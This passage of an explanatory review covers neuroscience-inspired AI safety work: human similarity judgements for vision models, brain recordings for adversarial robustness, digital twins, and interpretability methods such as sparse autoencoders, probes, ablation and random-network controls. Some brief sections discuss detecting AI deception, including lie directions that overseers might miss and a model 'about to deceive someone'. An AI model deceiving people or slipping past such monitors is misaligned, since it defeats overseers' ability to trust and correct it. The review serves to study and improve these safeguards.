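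3. They fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and because people disagree, the realistic maximum is about 66.7 per cent. Using a teacher was important because when the researchers fine-tuned students directly on THINGS, the students nearly always became worse at recognising ImageNet categories from one example. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and Dippel (2023) had found a similar problem in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*. Naively aligning representations with human judgements greatly changed which pictures lay close together and harmed later performance, so they looked for a transformation that corrected the broad structure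 and preserved the fine structure.

To test the student models, the 2024 study collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets of three pictures from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority choice 35 to 57 per cent of the time, and the fine-tuned ones 66 to 69 per cent. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models could exceed this because a model can predict the popular answer better than a person giving her own opinion. One of the original models had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, but after fine-tuning it placed them near other animals. Fine-tuning also made the models' uncertainty follow people's hesitation more closely, raising its correlation with response times on the same picture sets from less than 0.2 to about 0.5.

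### Do human judgements make vision models more robust?

Agreement with people is useful for safety mainly if it improves behaviour on new inputs. In one test, the researchers gave each model one labelled example per category and measured how well it recognised other examples. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and one model, DINOv2, became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds.

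They also tested distribution shift, a change between the training data and the data a system meets later. In the BREEDS tests, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. Fine-tuning improved every model on all four BREEDS tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by 9.5 at most. The average gain across six variants of ImageNet was 2.6 points.

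These gains are comparable to those of adversarial training on the same kind of test, though the pattern across the two datasets differs. A standard image transformer fine-tuned in this way scored 15.2 per cent on ImageNet-A and 40.2 per cent on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The corresponding scores for adversarial training, taken from a survey the researchers use for comparison, are 8.8 and 50.7 per cent.

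Human judgements account for only part of the improvement. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not learned from THINGS. Its students still made much of the gain in one-example accuracy, so a large part of that gain must come from the strong teacher and the method of transfer. The human judgements brought a small further improvement in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. They may matter more for distribution shift, since some students outperformed their teacher on one of the BREEDS tests. But SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained little or nothing on the variants of ImageNet, and got worse on some. If other models show the same pattern, human judgements will add less as ordinary training improves.

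None of these tests used calculated noise like that which made a network label a chihuahua as a microwave. Some evidence on such attacks comes from ClickMe, a dataset in which people clicked on the parts of an image that matter for recognising it. Mineault and colleagues describe a study that trained networks to focus on the same parts. The networks relied less on fine, fragile detail, resembled neurons in a monkey's visual cortex more closely, and resisted one type of attack better. This fits the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they learn fragile cues, since training on the clicks directs them to other cues.

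Google DeepMind (2025), which employs several of the researchers, presents the odd-one-out method as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". The claim is reasonable for vision, but the judgements concern objects such as animals, furniture and tools, so a system can't learn from them whether a deceived patient has consented. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their models ignore context, that similarity judgements may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws a technical system might be better without.

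### Recordings and robust vision

Training on brain recordings is more ambitious, because it relies on the network to pick up a protective feature that nobody has identified. According to Mineault and colleagues, nobody had tried the most direct version by 2024, which would be to train a network purely to imitate neurons on a large scale and then attack it. Earlier researchers instead trained networks to classify images and used recordings as an additional constraint. Mineault and colleagues list four such studies:

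| Recordings | How they entered the network | Test | Accuracy gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice | Matching of similarities | Small greyscale photographs with random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| 188 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a later area that responds to objects | Matching of similarities | Photographs with calculated attacks | 9.6% to 20.9% |
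| 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques | A first stage built to resemble that area | ImageNet photographs with calculated attacks | 18.1% to 37.1% |
| 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques | Predicting the neurons' responses as a second task | TinyImageNet-TC, a set of small photographs | 9.0% |

The figures are not comparable because the networks, images and disturbances all differed. Random noise is also a much easier test than an attack designed to defeat the network. The third study borrowed a design as well as data, so its large gains don't show what recordings alone can do as a training signal.

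The method's success is also puzzling, because the animals had looked at ordinary pictures, so the recordings contain no examples of how a brain responds to an attack. Mineault and colleagues say no theory explains why such networks become more robust. The recordings may steer a network towards coarse patterns in an image, which are harder to disturb than fine detail.

The researchers ran simulations in which a robust artificial network, the teacher, stood in for the brain. The first simulation used MNIST-1D, a collection of computer-generated "digits" that are each a row of 40 numbers. They made the teacher robust by adversarial training, then trained student networks with the same architecture. Some students learned only the teacher's labels, while others also learned to match the similarities between its activations at three layers. The matching used only ordinary examples. An attacker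 could then change each of the 40 numbers by up to 0.16.

With the smallest training set, of 5,000 examples, the results were:

| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and similarity matching | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Similarity matching gained 17 points, compared with 23 for adversarial training, even though the student never trained on an attacked example. This shows that activations on ordinary inputs can carry information about robustness. Combining the two methods added at most about 1 point to adversarial training alone, but Mineault and colleagues estimate that gaining 1 point by scaling up adversarial training would take about twice the computing power.

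The second simulation used CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs, with a larger robust teacher. Matching the teacher's similarities again helped when the measurements were clean. To imitate the imprecision of real recordings, the researchers added random noise of 5 or 10 per cent of the size of the activations. The gain shrank as the noise increased and eventually disappeared.

Real brains are harder to learn from than the teachers in either simulation. The students had the same architecture as their teachers, so they could easily form representations that suited the teachers. A convolutional network may have no comparable way to reproduce the responses of a monkey's visual cortex. Adversarial training had also made the simulated teachers robust, whereas the recordings in the first study came from mice. The robustness of human vision is not evidence that a mouse's visual cortex would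 resist the same attacks.

Mineault and colleagues' main criticism of the earlier studies is that most compared their networks with undefended ones. That comparison can't satisfy premise 5, because adversarial training also outperforms an undefended network, and in the simulation adversarial training outperformed similarity matching too. They conclude that the direct route from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow", but are more hopeful that understanding how brains form robust representations will inspire new algorithms.

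### Speech and language models

Brain recordings of people listening or reading might help a model learn something about meaning. Omer Moussa and two co-workers fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, a procedure they call *brain-tuning*. Mineault and colleagues report that the models relied less on low-level features of sound and became more capable at tasks such as speech recognition and identifying types of sentence. In the attempt closest to a safety problem, researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no effect. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data.

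In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead made language models less like the brain. A linear formula can partly predict a reader's brain activity from a language model's activations, and they call the accuracy of these predictions *brain alignment*. They wanted to know whether a model loses anything else when it loses this alignment.

Their recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second, and six people who read 11 stories from a radio programme. They used three fairly small models, BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, and trained each in three ways:

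- The *brain-misaligned* model continued to learn to predict words, while a second part of the network tried to predict brain activity. Training adjusted the shared representations to make that second task fail.
- The *brain-preserving* model went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order, so that they no longer corresponded to the text. This controlled for the effects of the procedure itself.
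- The *brain-tuned* model learned to predict both words and brain activity well.

Merlin and Toneva kept only comparisons in which the misaligned model had clearly lost brain alignment but predicted words about as well as the control. They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the brain-preserving models did better than the misaligned ones. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, fell just short of statistical significance for GPT-2 with the Harry Potter recordings (*p* = 0.055), and was inconsistent for GPT-2 with the radio stories. When the researchers averaged over all models and recordings, they found no significant difference in any single area of language.

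Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. But brain activity during reading depends on the grammar and meaning of the text. Training a model to discard everything that predicts this activity may therefore remove information about grammar and meaning, which any language task needs, whether or not the model otherwise resembles a brain. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffled images have no relation to the text. A stronger control would remove an equally informative signal derived from the text instead of a brain.

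The brain-tuned models did better than the brain-preserving ones in every setting, most clearly in grammar and meaning. This was an easier comparison than one with the original models, because the brain-preserving models had also gone through training designed to remove information. Compared with the original models, the brain-tuned models did better in most settings but worse in some. The experiment measured only linguistic competence, so it does not show whether brain alignment makes a model more honest, more robust or easier to control.

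### Adversarial images and human viewers

The case for copying human or monkey vision is based on the assumption that it resists attack. Several experiments on people suggest that human vision does so only to a degree.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues at Google showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second. The photographs had been altered to fool several neural networks at once, and the alterations also made people more likely to choose the wrong category. These errors might have depended on the brief viewing, which leaves the brain little time for further processing. But in 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, including Elsayed, found that such alterations influenced people even when they could look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of a picture and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat. They chose the version that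 the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the alteration was very slight.

These effects are much weaker than those on networks. People show a small bias in a forced choice, while a network can confidently call a dog a microwave. People are still far more robust than ordinary networks, but premise 1 should be worded more modestly than "people are not fooled". A network that copied human vision perfectly would also have whatever susceptibility people have.

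Attacks on networks that are already robust can have stronger effects on people. *MAME*, a study that uses people's feedback to explore which changes to an image they can perceive, cites work in which attacks on the later layers of robust networks also changed the category that people saw. This is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that robust networks and people use some of the same cues to recognise categories. If an attacker can fool a car only by making a stop sign look like something else to people too, a passenger has a chance to notice. The study's own results indicate that networks and people differ in the early stages of vision, even though engineers originally modelled those stages of convolutional networks on the visual cortex.

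Mineault and colleagues identify a lack of recordings of how neurons respond to adversarial images as a bottleneck for training AI on brain data. Such recordings could show where in the visual system the effect of the adversarial changes fades, and whether it fades at all in the areas that researchers usually record.

### Digital twins and the supply of data

One way to make the most of scarce recordings is a *sensory digital twin*, a network trained to predict how the neurons in a sensory area respond to any stimulus. A twin of a visual area typically has a shared *core* that converts each image into features, and a separate *readout* for each neuron that combines those features to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. Some twins also use the animal's eye position or pupil size. A good twin could produce unlimited responses without the noise of real recordings, and the CIFAR-10 simulation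 suggests that this would matter. Researchers could also examine the twin with interpretability tools and run experiments on it that would be impossible in a living animal.

To estimate how much recording a twin needs, Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies of mice and macaques. The measure was the share of explainable variance, meaning the variation in a neuron's responses that depends on the stimulus and not on noise. In each area, this share followed the curve

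*F* = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*),

where *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the formula contains the logarithm of time, each equal step along the curve requires multiplying the recording time by the same factor.

The curves imply that a twin would predict 80 per cent of the explainable variance after about 3 hours of recording in macaque primary visual cortex, 8 hours in mouse primary visual cortex, and 26 hours in macaque area V4, a later stage of visual processing. A single session with the best current electrodes lasts at most 3 to 4 hours, so V4 would need recordings over several days.

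These projections describe an average neuron's response to natural images, or in one study natural films. The studies differed in their stimuli and methods, and they tested the twins on images much like the training images, which Mineault and colleagues call a best-case scenario. A twin that reaches 80 per cent may therefore still predict the wrong response to an attacked image. The twin is itself an artificial network trained on ordinary pictures, so it could well be vulnerable to attack. Mineault and colleagues recommend adversarial training for twins, anchored to real responses to attacked images, so the recordings would not remove the need for adversarial training.

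The two parts of a twin, the core and the readout, also need different amounts of data. The core improves much more slowly as data is added. In a fit to data from mice, the constant *a* was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core, so an improvement that takes twice as much data for the readout would take about 185 times as much for the core. This matters because the core is the part that might contain a transferable solution, and if it is wrong, no amount of recording from one neuron will fully correct the predictions for that neuron. However, researchers can pool recordings from many neurons and animals to train a core. One group trained a core on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons, and then needed only 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match a twin trained on 76 minutes of that mouse's data alone.

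Human data are harder to obtain. Researchers rarely record single neurons in the human visual cortex, and each point in an fMRI image averages over tens of thousands of neurons. As a result, many different models fit the data equally well. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a twin on macaques first and then fine-tuning it on recordings from people, although the two species' visual systems differ. For language, they recommend at least tens of hours of recording per person, and ideally hundreds. The Courtois NeuroMod project, for example, recorded people watching about 50 hours of *Friends*.

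Asking people can also yield more information than recording their brains. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, while the best results that Mineault and colleagues found were about 7 for fMRI and about 13 for electrodes implanted in the human cortex. One estimate puts many other kinds of behaviour at no more than 10. Behavioural data is also far cheaper to collect, since anyone with a computer can pick the odd one out, whereas fMRI needs a scanner, a dedicated room and a technician. Recordings are therefore currently worth their cost mainly where they contain something that people can't or won't report. The null result on moral decisions came from such a case, and Mineault and colleagues propose longer recordings of people playing games that involve cooperation, ethical choices and guessing what others think.

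## Reading artificial networks with methods from neuroscience

AI researchers can borrow neuroscientists' methods of analysis as well as their recordings. These methods can be useful even if an artificial network doesn't resemble a brain. Mineault and colleagues count interpretability among the few areas where neuroscience has already helped AI safety, and they want neuroscientists to borrow the newer tools developed for AI interpretability.

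### Single neurons or populations

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the single neuron is the right unit for explaining perception. He thought a person's perceptions correspond to the activity of a fairly small number of cells, each standing for something specific. The extreme case is the *grandmother neuron*, a half-joking name for a cell that fires only when someone sees or thinks of her grandmother. The concept cells recorded in epilepsy patients come fairly close to this.

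Other neuroscientists look for meaning in the pattern of activity across a population of neurons. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. Each cell fired most for one preferred direction but also fired for many others, so no single cell revealed where the arm was going. The researchers drew an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, with a length that depended on how strongly the cell was firing. The sum of the arrows pointed close to the direction of the reach.

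Many neurons also respond to combinations of unrelated things, which neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that theorists see this as an advantage because it makes a population of neurons more flexible. Suppose a later neuron can only add up its inputs and has to respond to red circles and blue squares but not to blue circles or red squares. It can do this if some of its inputs respond specifically to red circles, but not if every input responds only to colour or only to shape.

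The same dispute recurred in AI. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) recall early reports of "cat neurons" in vision models and "gender neurons" in language models, but argue that many computations are best viewed as distributed. Artificial neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which interpretability researchers call *polysemanticity*. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. Neuroscientists have studied the benefits of this mixing, while interpretability researchers have mostly tried to undo it.

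### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network uses them to represent three features of a text:

| Feature, at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is in French | 1 | 0 |
| The text uses legal language | 0 | 1 |
| The text names a place | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to French and to place names, and neuron 2 responds to legal language and to place names, so neither has a single meaning. If neuron 1's activation is 0.6, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether the text contains a little French or names a place.

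Looking at both neurons helps, but activations of 0.6 and 0.8 still have two exact explanations. The text could name a place, at strength 1, or it could contain both French, at 0.6, and legal language, at 0.8. If French and legal language rarely occur together, the place name is the more likely explanation. It also has the smaller total strength, 1 instead of 1.4, so a program could find it by looking for the smallest total.

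That rule fails when features do occur together. A French contract that names no place gives activations of 1 and 1, and the true explanation has a total strength of 2. But a place name at 1.25 plus French at 0.25 gives the same activations with a total of 1.5, so the program would wrongly report a place name.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The preference for a few active features comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. They started from the idea, which Barlow had also held, that the visual system describes each image with as few active cells as possible. Their method, *sparse coding*, describes a patch of a photograph as a sum of learned patterns and tries to minimise

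Σₓ [*I*(*x*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*)]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ).

Here *I*(*x*) is the brightness of pixel *x*, φᵢ is a pattern and *a*ᵢ is the strength of that pattern in this patch. The first term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the patch and the sum of patterns. The second is a penalty that grows with the strengths, and λ sets how much it counts. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with random patterns and take a patch from a photograph of a natural scene.
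2. Keep the patterns fixed and find the strengths that make the whole expression as small as possible.
3. Keep those strengths fixed and adjust the patterns slightly to reduce the reconstruction error.
4. Repeat with many more patches.

The program learned small edges and bars, each at a particular position, angle and scale, although nobody had designed it to look for edges. These patterns are much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Other methods that look for statistically independent patterns also produce edges, so the result doesn't prove that the cortex uses the same procedure.

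A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It replaces the photograph with the activations of a layer. It also saves time, because it calculates the strengths in one step instead of searching for them afresh for every input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form, which in simpler notation is

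*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)  and  *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*.

The encoder *E* turns the activations *h* into feature strengths *z*, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder *D* turns the strengths back into a reconstruction *ĥ*. The terms *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so in the example above the columns would be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). As in sparse coding, training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. A popular variant, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and discards the rest, so it doesn't need the penalty.

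### What sparse autoencoders have found

In 2023 two groups applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. Researchers at Anthropic rewrote the activity of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In 2024 OpenAI extended the method to GPT-4 with 16 million features, and Anthropic extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million. One of Claude's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers held this feature at a very high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

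Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, say this work is motivated by the hope that researchers who could list every feature in a model might be able to check a safety property such as "a model will never lie". That seems to require that a network has one correct set of features and that sparse autoencoders find it. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared between two runs if it had a counterpart in the other run pointing within about 45 degrees of the same direction.

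Two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent of them. Two runs on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, with about 33,000 features, shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given run still appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in another run responded to fragments inside longer words. An auditor who finds no feature for lying therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent lying, because one might appear in another run.

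Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a match in about 75 per cent of the others. Most features recurred in nearly all of the autoencoders, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used a looser rule for a match and the models differ.

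Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much these unstable features matter by removing some of them from the reconstruction and passing the result back to GPT-2. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because they are active less often. Unstable features also tended to concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

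The unstable features covered roughly the same region of activation space in each run, so they may be more than noise. Sparse autoencoders seem to divide some regions of this space arbitrarily, much as two surveyors might describe the same field, one using lines that run north and east and the other using lines that run north-east and north-west.

The removal test measured average predictions on ordinary text. Removing a feature that mattered only in the rare cases when a model was about to deceive someone would hardly affect that average, so the result is less reassuring for safety than for interpretability in general. As a partial remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built a new sparse autoencoder from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

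Sparse autoencoders have also been compared with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes that read sparse-autoencoder features against ordinary probes that read the raw activations, using 113 datasets and difficult conditions such as few examples, unreliable labels and a shift between training and test data. The ordinary probes were better on average in every condition, and adding sparse autoencoders to a researcher's toolkit brought no consistent gain. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Removing sparse-autoencoder features worked well for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce, but adjusting such features worked less well than other methods for removing knowledge about bioweapons.

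An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might reveal a property that nobody suspected, though the 113 datasets do not test this ability. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) casts doubt on how much of what sparse autoencoders find belongs to the network. In some of the paper's autoencoders, either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values throughout training. On a test that predicts a property from five features, these scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones. Among thousands of random directions, a few probably correlate with almost any property, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that the features belong to the network.

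### Lesions, stimulation and decoding

Three other interpretability methods have close counterparts in neuroscience:

| In brains | In artificial networks | What a clear result shows | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions and temporary silencing | Ablation | The behaviour tested depended on this part | Other parts compensate and hide the part's role |
| Stimulation | Steering | This activity is enough to change the behaviour | The change works through a route the system doesn't normally use |
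| Decoding from recordings | Probes | The information is present | The system doesn't use the information |

Damage to one part of a brain may impair one ability but not another simply because the first ability is more fragile. Neuroscientists therefore prefer a *double dissociation*, in which damage to region A impairs ability X but not Y, and damage to region B impairs Y but not X. The same logic applies to ablating parts of an artificial network.

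Ablation can also miss a part that matters. If two parts of a network can each produce the right answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In 2023 researchers found something similar in language models, which they called the hydra effect. When they removed one layer, later layers partly made up for the loss. A damaged brain may take weeks to reorganise, but a network can compensate immediately, with no change to its weights, because later layers respond to the altered activations.

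The result also depends on what replaces the missing activity. Researchers may use zero, an average, random noise or the activity from a different input. Zero is simple, but some parts of a network are never at zero in normal use. Later layers may therefore fail because their input is unusual, not because they lack the information.

Stimulation can show that a pattern of activity is enough to cause a behaviour. In 2012 researchers used light to reactivate neurons that had been active while mice learned to fear a box. The mice then froze in a different box where nothing bad had happened to them. Serre and Pavlick describe a parallel in language models, where adding one vector to the activations for "good" can produce the antonym "bad" and adding another can produce the Spanish word "bueno". Neither experiment shows that the behaviour always arises this way.

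Knowing where a network stores something doesn't guarantee control over it either. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses studies of how a GPT model recalls facts. Researchers had found that its middle layers carry factual information, and expected to be able to edit a fact by changing those layers. A later study found that knowing the location did not lead to effective editing. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers had misjudged what those layers do because nobody had worked out the steps by which the model produces its answer.

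Research on deception in people has run into similar problems. He et al. report that parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, and that magnetic stimulation of the brain can influence how often people choose to deceive. Researchers still debate whether those areas are necessary for deception. If they found a direction in a language model that was active during lies and made lies more likely when amplified, they would still need to ask whether the model could lie without it. If it could, an overseer who watched only that direction would miss some lies.

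Researchers must also choose how complex to make a decoder or probe. A very simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complex form, while a powerful one may work out the answer from information in the network's activity, so its success doesn't show that the network had worked it out. Neuroscientists also use *encoding models*, which work in the opposite direction and predict a system's activity from known features. He et al. note that these models are rare in interpretability, although they would measure how much of a network's activity researchers have not yet explained.

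### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a system engineers already understood. They used an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early home computers, as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out, such as one that adds two numbers. A good method should lead a researcher towards that description.

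They first removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn. Of these removals, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped some games but not others. Each of those 385 transistors does a simple job, such as part of an addition, that some games happen to need while they start, though a researcher might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a visual neuron's firing rate might. But the five examples that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting that brightness. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

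They also tried Granger causality, a test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence its accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some correctly matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but this did little to explain how the chip carries out instructions.

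A shortage of data can't explain these failures, since the simulation supplied the state of every transistor at every moment. However, a chip has much less redundancy than a brain or a trained network, so removing one small part often breaks it. Jonas and Kording also say that the lesions might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game. And they did not try stimulation or copying activity from one run into another, which are among the main tools of interpretability. Their study is good evidence that recording activity and removing parts can produce convincing but wrong explanations, though it doesn't show that every method would fail.

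Full access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. People often object to comparisons with neuroscience because researchers can record, copy and alter every part of an artificial network, but the simulated chip was just as accessible. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites a similar observation by Gao and Ganguli that researchers can simulate artificial networks completely, yet most would readily accept that they don't understand them.

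Full access is more valuable for checking the methods. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that testing on data where the truth is known is a standard part of developing a new method. Vilas and colleagues suggest testing methods on systems whose design principles are known, to see whether the methods can reject a false explanation.

### Random networks as controls

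Another way to check a method is to apply it to a system known not to contain what the researcher is looking for. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results in the usual way. Some points in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the analysis tested so many points. If a scan has 10,000 points, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, about 500 will pass even if none of them is responding. Neuroscientists can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold when they test many points.

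*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of the language model BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing about language. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether its activations represented which ones were favourable. Many of its activity patterns correlated with the answer, and a probe predicted the answer better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn to tell "dreadful" from "delightful" from those differences alone. A stricter threshold removes the weak correlations, but it can't prevent a probe from succeeding in this way.

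The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and compare the results. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 85 per cent accuracy, 35 points better than a coin toss. If probes of the random copies reach 75 per cent, training has added only 10 points. Twenty copies are enough to meet the conventional 5 per cent significance threshold if the trained network scores higher than all of them, because the chance of that would be only 1 in 21 if training made no difference. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

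Random weights are only one possible control. A researcher could also randomise a single block of the network to find out whether that block matters, or shuffle the labels to see how well a probe does when there is nothing to find. Other work has found that many kinds of analysis can give plausible results on random networks. For example, maps of the pixels that supposedly explain an image classifier's decision can look plausible even when its weights are random, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random language models.

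Random controls can't determine which of several explanations is right. Researchers often test an explanation by keeping only the parts of the network it names and removing everything else. In the earlier example, where two parts can each produce the answer, "part A does it" and "part B does it" both pass this test. The two explanations are also equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them. Removing both parts, and then each in turn, would show that either part can produce the answer without the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many common interpretability questions lack a unique answer for reasons like this, and that researchers should report all the explanations that fit their evidence. They can rule out some of these explanations by running more varied interventions, which is easier than in neuroscience because they have full access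 to the network.

The paper argues that many of the improvements in tools so far, such as limits on how complex a probe may be, were statistical remedies, though they weren't described that way. This is its answer to the objection that better tools will solve these problems without new statistics. It accepts that exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas rather than confirm them, doesn't need the same controls.

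### Explanation at several levels

Jonas and Kording knew what was missing from their results because they knew how the chip worked at each of Marr's levels, from the task it performs to the transistors. Two groups have proposed that interpretability researchers aim for explanations of the same kind. Vilas and colleagues think that many studies stop once they have located a part that affects a behaviour, and they use factual recall to show what a fuller account would contain:

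- *The problem.* Given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), return the matching attribute (Paris).
- *The algorithm.* Raise the scores of everything associated with France, such as Paris, wine and the euro. Raise the scores of everything associated with capitals, such as Paris, Rome and Tokyo. Add the scores and choose the highest, which is Paris.
- *The basic operations.* Each association could come from a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the input and one that supplies the associated information.
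- *The implementation.* Particular layers of the transformer could hold these pairs.

An account this detailed makes testable predictions. If it is right, the detecting vectors in those layers should respond to words such as "France", and their partners should raise the scores of French things. An untrained model should not show the same pattern. Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea of a *severe test*, which an explanation would probably fail if it were false. They also want researchers to check whether an explanation holds for other subjects, other models and the messy questions that real users ask.

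He and his colleagues apply Marr's levels to deception. They would first define deception in an AI system and measure when it occurs, while varying the prompts and the training. They would then ask how the model represents the truth and any intention to deceive, and whether it uses one procedure for all deception or several. They would look for the units and circuits involved only after that. In their view, most interpretability research has concentrated on the circuits and neglected the definition.

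The neuroscientist György Buzsáki disagrees with starting at the top. He argues that everyday terms such as "memory" can mislead researchers, who should first document what neurons do and then ask what function this could serve. Vilas and colleagues reply that working from the bottom up also depends on assumptions, for instance about which parts to record, and recommend using both approaches so that each can correct the other. They point to large projects that mapped the brain's connections in the hope that this would lead to explanations of thought. Critics say these projects promised too much.

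Both frameworks are proposals, and neither comes with an experiment showing that it helps researchers explain models better. There is still a strong case for defining the behaviour first when the aim is safety. A probe trained on false statements about geography may work well on similar statements, but whether it detects deception also depends on how it classifies honest mistakes, fiction, and true statements that a model uses to mislead.

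## Separate parts for separate functions

If each part of a network had one job, researchers could study the network part by part, and perhaps switch off a part whose job they didn't want done. A *module* is a part of a system that does one job and depends little on the other parts. But people who call a brain or a network modular may mean any of three things, which a company's translators can illustrate. The translators have a *location* if they all sit on the third floor. They are *specialised* if they only translate. They are *independent* if they and the accounts department can each work without the other. Translators scattered over ten offices could still be specialised and independent.

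A module must be specialised and independent. Being in one place only makes it easier to find. Independence matters most to someone who wants to edit or remove a part, because without it, changing that part also affects others.

### Specialised areas in the brain

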